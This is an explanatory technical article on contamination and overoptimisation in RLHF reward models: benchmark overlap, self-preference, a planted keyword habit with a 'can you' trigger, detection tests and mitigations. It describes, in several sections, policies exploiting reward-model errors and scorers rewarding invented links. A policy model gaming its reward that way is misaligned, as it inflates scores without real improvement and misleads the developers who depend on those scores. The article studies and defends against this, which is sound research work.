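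Scalar reward models have a milder form of the same preference. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen rank eight language models' responses to 977 prompts. Tulu is a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI fine-tuned from Llama. Each group of reward models ranked its own base model's responses slightly higher than the other groups did. All the groups ranked the same responses, so differences in quality can't explain this. The preference remained when the researchers separated the reward models by training data, which fits the earlier evidence that reward models inherit values from their base models.

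### When the test resembles the training data

If a comparison in a reward model's test also appears in its training data, the model may reproduce the label it learned. If only the prompt appears, the model may still benefit, for example by having learned the correct answer to a mathematics problem.

Suppose a test has 1,000 pairs, and 200 of them overlap with the training data. The reward model ranks 95% of those correctly and 70% of the other 800. Its reported accuracy is therefore (190 + 560) / 1,000 = 75%, which overstates its accuracy on new pairs by five points. In general, the overstatement is the overlapping share times the difference in accuracy between the two groups, here 0.2 × 25 points. A second reward model that was trained on none of the pairs and scored 73% on both groups would look worse than the first, though it is three points better on new pairs.

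This calculation assumes that the 200 pairs are no easier than the rest. If a reward model that wasn't trained on them also gets 95% of them right, the difference comes from their difficulty, not the overlap.

The best-documented overlap is between RewardBench and the Skywork data. In *MagPie RewardBench Contamination*, Lambert traced most of it to the Magpie Ultra dataset. Its creators gave Llama 3.1 405B an empty chat template, so the model generated both the user's request and the answer. Some of these requests matched RewardBench prompts almost word for word. Lambert suspects that Meta had trained Llama on those prompts. If so, they entered the dataset through Llama, without anyone copying them from the benchmark.

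Lambert's script looks for runs of at least seven words that appear in both sets of prompts. It found matches for 673 RewardBench prompts, of which 530 were about mathematics or code. Liu and colleagues used the script to check other public datasets and their own corrected version:

| Preference dataset | RewardBench prompts with a match | Training prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 800 | 15,349 |
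| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |
| Skywork 80K, version 0.1 | 673 | 5,402 |
| Skywork 80K, version 0.2 (corrected) | 460 | 445 |

The correction removed 92% of the matching training prompts, but 460 RewardBench prompts still had a match because the team cleaned only the Magpie Ultra part. Some of these matches may be harmless, since a seven-word overlap can be a stock phrase. The script also checks only prompts, not responses, so a match doesn't show that the reward model was trained on the test comparison.

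It is much less clear that the overlap inflated anyone's score. The corrected Skywork models scored slightly higher on RewardBench overall than the originals. In the reasoning category, which contains the mathematics and code questions, accuracy rose by 0.5 points for the smaller model and 2.0 for the larger one. Liu and colleagues suspect that many of the deleted comparisons had preference labels that conflicted with RewardBench's. Removing every remaining match barely changed the scores further. In their work on the next generation of models, Liu and colleagues also trained a reward model on Magpie Ultra alone. It scored only 68.1% on RewardBench, while several other public datasets produced scores of 85% or more.

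Teams can also overfit to a benchmark that doesn't overlap with their training data, by trying many selections of that data and keeping the one that scores best. Further filtering raised the larger Skywork model's RewardBench score from 93.8% to 96.8%, but the team didn't release that version. They wanted to test it in RLHF first, and said they couldn't tell whether the gain was real or a result of overfitting.

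Word matching misses near-copies, such as a paraphrased question or a multiple-choice question with its options reordered. *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (Zhilin Wang, 2025) looked for signs of them in second-generation Skywork models, whose training data is not public. Wang used 154 questions from JudgeBench, another benchmark, that tell the model to end by repeating its answer letter five times. He deleted that instruction from the questions and the repeated letters from the responses, leaving the answers themselves unchanged.

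Accuracy fell by 4.6 to 5.9 points for four Skywork models, but by 13.6 points, from 80.5% to 66.9%, for the leading one. Its drop exceeded that of the nearest similar model by about 14 questions. Wang considers this possible evidence of contamination. The model may have seen near-copies of the questions or learned to rely on the repeated letters in some other way.

RewardBench 2 avoids much of the old overlap by using new material. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased requests from real users, and the responses come from 20 models or from people. Malik and colleagues also checked the prompts against 20 common tests of language models and removed any overlap, which makes the benchmark more independent of the tests a team later runs on its policy. The benchmark can still be contaminated in future, because anyone can add the published prompts to their training data.

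Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original. The drop doesn't measure past contamination, because the new questions are harder and most require picking one correct response from four instead of two. Scores on the two benchmarks correlated less strongly for other developers' reward models than for those Malik and colleagues had trained themselves, which is a better clue. They think some developers may have tuned their models to the original benchmark.

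### Why two scorers can agree on a false improvement

RLHF trains the policy to raise its reward-model score, so a higher score can reflect both better responses and the reward model's errors. Suppose a response's true quality is 0 or 1, the reward model adds an error of 0 or 1, and all four combinations are equally common. The average score is 1. Training then teaches the policy to write only responses that score 2, which have a quality of 1 and an error of 1. The average score rises by 1, but average quality rises by only 0.5.

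Now a team checks the result with a second scorer, which makes errors of the same size:

| Errors of the second scorer | Its average before | Its average after | Apparent gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the first scorer's | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The same on half the responses, unrelated on the rest | 1 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Always the same | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

A second reward model trained on the same comparisons, or built on the same base model, probably falls in the middle row. For example, the reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained agreed more closely when they shared a pretraining run. Sharing preference data could have a similar effect, since both models would learn the same wrong labels and biased pairs from the policy. Even a clean new test set might not expose this, because both scorers can still overrate what the policy now writes.

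### Where shared lineage may help

A reward model's relatedness to the policy makes it a poor independent check on that policy, but may make it more useful for training it. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the same starting policy, Tulu 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning, against each of 17 reward models. They tested the resulting policies on nine tasks, on which the starting policy averaged 54.1. They also used each reward model to pick the best of 16 responses from the starting policy, on a somewhat different set of tasks.

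| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Policy after PPO | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 built on Tulu, trained on prompts like those used in PPO | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| 3 built on Tulu, deliberately poor | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |
| 2 built on Tulu, trained only on Skywork data | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |
| 3 built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |

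The three Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at picking responses, but they improved the policy by at most 2.3 points. The good Tulu-based ones improved it by 5.4 to 6.6 points, and among them a higher benchmark score made little difference. Choosing the reward model with the highest benchmark score would therefore have produced a worse policy.

Self-preference can't easily explain the benefit, because the policy did better on outside tasks as well as on its reward model's scores. "Lineage" also has a narrow meaning here. Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both started from the same pretrained Llama model, so sharing a pretrained base was not enough. The reward models that worked well started from checkpoints of Tulu itself, taken after different stages of its fine-tuning.

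Malik and colleagues don't establish why this helps. The Llama-based reward models could rank the starting policy's responses well, so the problem was probably in the scores they gave nearby responses or in what happened as the policy changed. A difference in the scale of the scores could also explain the gap, since scale affects PPO. The gap remained when the researchers weakened the KL penalty, but that doesn't rule out scale. The result is a good reason to test a reward model in training before adopting it. It is weaker evidence that reward models related to the policy generally work better for training, because the experiment included only three Llama-based reward models and one policy.

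## How can contamination be detected and limited?

A team that suspects contamination can begin by searching its own records, which takes almost no effort, and train extra reward models only if the easier checks are inconclusive. Most of the checks test whether data connected with the policy changed how the reward model scores some feature of a response. Deciding whether that change is an error also requires human judgements.

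### Records and overlap searches

For every comparison, the team should record which model and checkpoint generated each response, which person or model labelled the pair, and in which round. It should also store the probability that the source model assigned to each response. Doing this during sampling takes almost no extra computation, and the probability can't be recovered once the weights are gone.

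Bai and colleagues kept their data sorted by source, so they could test their final reward model on each source separately. It was right on 74% of comparisons from the original model, 70% of those from rejection sampling and 67% of those from the RLHF policies. A single average would not have shown that the model was least accurate on the responses most like those it had to score during RLHF training. It also helps to record who labelled each comparison. When the team vetted its crowdworkers, about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data, so a reward model could easily have learned a few people's tastes.

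If a team records the source of each preference pair, it can count, for each source, how often a feature appears only in the chosen response and how often only in the rejected one. For example, if labellers like closing summaries, they should choose responses with summaries more often in every source's pairs. If this happens only in the policy's pairs, the policy's good answers probably happen to contain summaries.

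A search for overlap between training and test data should cover responses as well as prompts. Exact matching finds copies once capitals and spacing are standardised, and searching for shared runs of words finds lightly edited copies. Comparing embeddings (vectors that represent a text's meaning) also finds many paraphrases, but someone has to choose a similarity threshold and read the borderline cases.

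Careless splitting can create overlap between the training and test sets. Each conversation in Bai and colleagues' data typically gave about four comparisons. If a team with such data put a random 5% of comparisons in the test set, almost every test comparison would have another from the same conversation in the training set. Assigning each whole conversation to one set avoids this.

### Matched pairs

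Once the team suspects a feature, it can score pairs of responses that differ only in that feature. The result needs a baseline, and 50% is often the wrong one. In the keyword experiments by Hahm and colleagues, the labeller preferred the version with the keyword in only about 21% of matched pairs, and the four unrelated reward models scored it higher in 13% to 30%. A reward model that scored it higher in half the pairs would therefore have overrated the keyword.

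This test takes little work beyond writing the pairs, but it can find only features someone thought to check. The pairs may also differ in other ways, since forcing a keyword into most sentences tends to make the writing worse. Having people judge the same pairs helps, because any loss of quality affects their choices too.

### Retraining with and without the policy's outputs

A matched-pair test can show that a reward model favours a feature, but not where it learned that preference. To check whether the preference came from the policy's outputs, the team can retrain the reward model with and without those outputs.

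Suppose the suspected feature is a closing summary. The team trains three reward models on its full dataset, each with a different random seed. It trains three more on a dataset of the same size in which comparisons from other models replace those containing the policy's responses. All six then score the same matched pairs. The table gives the average margin in favour of the version with a summary.

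| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With policy data | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Without policy data | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The averages differ by 0.50, which is ten times the standard deviation between seeds in each group (0.05). Chance differences between training runs are very unlikely to explain this gap, so the policy data increased the reward for summaries.

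The datasets have to be the same size, because otherwise the difference might come from having less data. The replacement comparisons should also use similar prompts and the same labellers. Even then, the test compares the policy's data with replacement data that may have its own distinctive patterns.

The 0.50 difference shows that the policy's outputs influenced the reward model, but the influence could be good or bad. To find out which, the team asks people to judge the matched pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a margin of 0.60 predicts that people prefer the version with a summary about 65% of the time, and a margin of 0.10 predicts about 52%. If people choose the summary about 65% of the time, the reward model learned something true from the policy's outputs that the other data had missed, whereas a rate of about 52% means it learned an error. With 400 independent judgements, the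 standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, small enough to tell these results apart.

The dataset without policy data has to be thoroughly clean, since the keyword spread when only 5% of the pairs were skewed. If the team removes the current policy's responses but keeps those of a predecessor with the same habit, both groups of reward models may favour the habit, and the test will not detect it.

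The test requires training six reward models but no policies. The three models trained without policy data are useful only for diagnosis, because they were never trained to rank the responses that the policy now generates.

### Looking for clusters of responses

Hahm and colleagues also propose a detector that doesn't require a suspected feature. Their keyword policy tended to write either good answers with the keyword or bad answers without it, so its responses to a prompt should fall into two groups with different scores. The detector works on one prompt at a time:

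1. Sample 512 responses and convert each into a vector, using the last hidden state of Qwen2.5-7B.
2. Label the half with the higher reward-model scores "high" and the rest "low".
3. On 256 of the responses, find the direction in the vector space that best separates high from low.
4. Project the other 256 onto that direction and apply the dip test, which checks whether the values form more than one peak.

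Of 200 prompts, the detector flagged 50 for the keyword policy and only 2 for an ordinary policy fine-tuned on Anthropic's data. It was much less reliable at identifying which prompts contained the trigger phrase "can you". Its AUROC was 0.74, meaning a randomly chosen prompt with the trigger had a 74% chance of giving a stronger signal than one without it, compared with 50% for guessing.

Hahm and colleagues report a false positive rate of 56%, but this appears to be the share of flagged prompts that were false alarms, since their appendix gives a precision of 0.44. At that precision, about 22 of the 50 flagged prompts contained the trigger and about 28 did not. Given the recall of 0.56, about 39 of the 200 prompts contained the trigger, which fits its frequency in the dataset. The false positive rate in the usual sense, the share of prompts without the trigger that were flagged, was therefore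 about 17% (28 of about 161).

The detector is more promising as a warning about a whole policy than as a way to find the trigger. "Can you" was the most common two-word phrase in the flagged prompts, with 28 occurrences, but "of the" had 27. A team that didn't already know the trigger would have to compare these counts with how often each phrase appears across all the prompts.

Two clusters don't prove contamination either. Some of the false alarms came from prompts where none of the 512 responses contained the keyword, probably because the reward model was separating good answers from bad ones. A policy that sometimes refuses a request and sometimes complies could plausibly also produce two clusters. A habit that varies by degree, such as length, might not produce separate clusters. Running the detector on 200 prompts also requires generating 102,400 responses.

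### A held-out reward model

A team can also check for problems while the policy trains. Bai and colleagues randomly split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They optimised policies against one, the training model, and used the other, the test model, only to score the results.

The two models' scores agreed closely at first, but after about 150,000 training samples the training model gave higher scores. The team took this as a sign that the policy had begun to exploit the training model's errors. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones. Because each model's scores have an arbitrary baseline, a team repeating this should compare changes in score since the start of training.

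Splitting the data leaves each reward model with half as many comparisons. In these experiments, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the dataset's size, so each halving should lower accuracy by about the same number of percentage points whether the dataset is large or small. A team could train its final reward model on all the data and use the split only for diagnosis.

A random split is good at revealing errors that only one model makes. Bai and colleagues warn that the experiment isn't conclusive, because both models may fail in the same way. If both halves of the data contain responses from the same policy, both very likely reflect its habits. A random half of the keyword policy's comparisons would be about as skewed as the whole, so both reward models would learn to favour the keyword. The policy could then add the keyword to every response, and both models' scores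 would rise together.

Splitting the data by source reveals this kind of contamination. A test model trained only on other models' responses should not learn to favour the keyword, so its score will rise less than the original reward model's when the policy adds it. But the test model's score may also rise less because its training data included no responses like the policy's, so people need to judge a sample of the responses on which the two models disagree.

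### Reward models designed to resist irrelevant features

Hahm and colleagues tested three existing methods for stopping policies from exploiting reward models. InfoRM trains a reward model to keep as little information about the response as possible while still predicting the labels. WARM averages the weights of several reward models trained from the same starting point with different settings. RRM adds comparisons in which the rejected response was written for a different prompt.

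| Reward model | Prefers the keyword in matched pairs | Highest keyword share under PPO | Policy's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoRM | 87.0% | 59% | 64% |
| WARM | 96.8% | 100% | over 90% |
| RRM | 62.6% | 67% | 70% |

The win rate compares each trained policy with the starting one, so 50% means no improvement. With InfoRM and RRM, the keyword appeared less often, but the responses improved much less.

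InfoRM and WARM favoured the keyword in matched pairs even more often than the ordinary reward model did. This makes sense because InfoRM is trained to keep information that predicts the labels, and the keyword predicts them. WARM's averaging cancels errors that differ between reward models, but all of them were trained on the same skewed comparisons. The lower keyword share under InfoRM is therefore probably due more to slower training than to a less biased reward.

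RRM did change the bias, because its added comparisons often make a good answer lose for answering the wrong question. With this policy, the good answers are the ones with the keyword, so the keyword often appears in the losing response. In the augmented data, 10.32% of pairs had the keyword only in the chosen response and 4.11% only in the rejected one. In the earlier one-feature model, these proportions lower the weight on the keyword from 5.8 to about 0.9.

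The keyword became more common when the researchers used each of these three reward models to pick the best of several responses. The trade-off between bias and quality may come largely from the policy, which rarely wrote good answers without the keyword.

### Keeping data separate, and what it costs

**Responses from several generators** can break the correlation between a habit and quality, provided that some good responses lack the habit. But if one generator is much better than the others, its style will appear mostly in chosen responses, creating a new correlation. The dataset therefore also needs pairs in which both responses come from the same generator.

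Labelled matched pairs should be more efficient when the team knows which habit to target. In the earlier model with v points for quality and w for the keyword, the policy's comparisons fixed only the sum v + w, at about 5.8. Adding matched pairs would also fix w at about −1.3, and therefore v at about 7.1. These values fit both kinds of data, so the matched pairs don't have to outnumber the policy's comparisons. A reward model that couldn't detect quality would need about 3,600 matched pairs, on top of the original 5,120 comparisons, to bring w to zero. None of the methods that Hahm and colleagues tested adds matched pairs, so this remains a prediction from a very simple model.

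**Older data** helps if it came from a source without the policy's habit. Hahm and colleagues pooled five rounds of comparisons, but the same policy or its descendants had written them all, so the older rounds contained the habit too. Old labels may also follow guidelines that the team has since changed.

Unrelated labellers protect well against preference leakage, where a judge favours a model trained on the judge's outputs, but they do little about a skew towards a habit that does accompany better answers. Where GPT-4.1 had ranked a response with the keyword first and one without it last, Gemini 3 Pro agreed on the order in 99.8% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 99.4%. Labels from another model family would therefore have left the skew almost unchanged.

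**Fresh human checks** take time and money, and people miss errors they don't look up. Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, yet the crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web addresses that didn't work. A reward model trained on those choices could learn to score invented links highly. A second group of people working in the same way would probably approve of the links too, so a check for this problem has to include opening them.

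To keep **separate evaluation prompts**, a team only has to give up training on them. These prompts have to stay out of both policy training and reward-model training, because teams often use the same prompts for both. However, new prompts don't remove a habit from the policy's answers. When Hahm and colleagues collected comparisons on prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset they hadn't used to build the keyword policy, 30.45% of pairs still had the keyword only in the chosen response and 0.04% only in the rejected one.

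**Importance weighting** adapts old comparisons to a new policy without collecting new ones. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* multiplies each comparison's training loss by

[π(chosen) · π(rejected)] / [π₀(chosen) · π₀(rejected)]

where π is the current policy and π₀ is the model that wrote the responses. In summarisation experiments with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the share of summaries that a gold reward model preferred to the reference summaries rose from 62.9% under ordinary PPO to 73.6%, averaged over three seeds.

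The weighting may explain little of that gain. Raw weights vary so much that the method raises them to the power 0.001. A pair that is e¹⁰⁰ times less likely under the current policy then gets a weight of about 0.90 instead of practically zero, so most comparisons probably count almost equally. The method also resets the KL penalty's reference to the latest policy at each stage. In a single-seed comparison, ordinary PPO reached 59.6%, PPO with only the new KL reference reached 67.5%, and the full method reached 68.6% after two stages and 71.7% after three.

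Importance weighting requires the source model's probability for every response and repeated retraining of the reward model. It addresses distribution shift but not contamination, because a pair's weight depends on the two responses and not on which one won. If the current policy differs from the old one only in how often it uses the keyword, all pairs with the keyword on one side get the same weight. The comparisons stay just as skewed, so the reward model's preference for the keyword doesn't change.

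*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) starts with a reward model trained on older preferences and keeps adapting it to the policy's latest responses during PPO. It reports faster training and better results on a separate evaluation set. Because the policy's responses shape the reward model throughout, this method would need the same contamination checks as ordinary retraining.

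### The leakage controls in SeekJudge

Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) document several of these precautions in *SeekJudge*. They trained a judge for agents that operate a computer by looking at screenshots and clicking. The judge rates a completed attempt on seven scales, such as progress toward the goal, and a small regression model turns the ratings into one score.

The researchers identified three places where information from the evaluations could leak into the judge, including its training data and the prompts for the larger model that supplied training examples. They made sure that none of the 10,905 training tasks shared a goal with any test benchmark or reinforcement-learning environment. They tuned the prompts on about 20 attempts labelled by a person and about 1,000 progress descriptions written by another model, and never on benchmark labels.

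The third was the regression model, which they had fitted on the same three benchmarks they used to test the judge. To measure the effect, they divided the data into five parts and scored each part with a regression model fitted on the other four. The judge's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, changed from 76.6 to 75.9, from 74.2 to 75.8 and from 85.1 to 84.6 on the three benchmarks. The leak made almost no difference, probably because a small model with only seven inputs can't memorise much.

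For reinforcement learning, Wan and colleagues fitted a second regression model on about 1,000 attempts by the untrained policy. The labels came from the automatic rules of OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark, and the same rules measured the trained policy's success. The judge was therefore fitted on the policy's outputs, with labels from the grader used in the test. To check whether this mattered, they repeated one experiment with the first regression model, which was fitted without any of the policy's attempts.

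| Reward | Success on test tasks |
|---|---|
| OSWorld's rules | 30.4% |
| SeekJudge, fitted on the policy's attempts | 38.8% |
| SeekJudge, fitted without them | 36.5% |

Removing the policy's attempts reduced performance by 2.3 percentage points, which is close to the standard deviation between repeated runs (about 2.0). Most of the advantage over the rules remained, so the policy's attempts were not the main source of that advantage. This test works like the retraining test above, but with one run per condition, so it can't rule out a small effect.

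The researchers also used OSWorld's rules as an independent second scorer during training. The table shows how many percentage points the pass rate rose over 75 steps according to each judge and the rules. CUAJudge and OS-Themis are earlier judges.

| Judge used as the reward | Rise according to the judge | Rise according to the rules | Unconfirmed rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 |
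| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 25.0 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 |

The judges were frozen during training, so the unconfirmed rise is a sign of overoptimisation, not contamination. The rules are still a more independent check than a second reward model trained on similar data, but they also make mistakes. On a separate set of attempts, the rules and another AI judge disagreed 71 times, and a person who didn't know which verdict came from which sided with the AI judge in 48 of those cases. So some of the unconfirmed rise may be real improvement that the rules missed.

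One of the three benchmarks is less independent of the judges. Wan and colleagues built it and kept only the attempts that left SeekJudge's teacher models unsure. They also used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to flag suspicious labels, then tested Codex on the corrected set. People made every correction and changed only 12 of the 278 labels, but they reviewed only the labels Codex had flagged, which could slightly favour Codex. The researchers point to AgentRewardBench, whose attempts they didn't select, as a second test. SeekJudge led CUAJudge by 14.0 F1 points there and by 5.7 on their own benchmark, so the selection doesn't seem to have created its lead.
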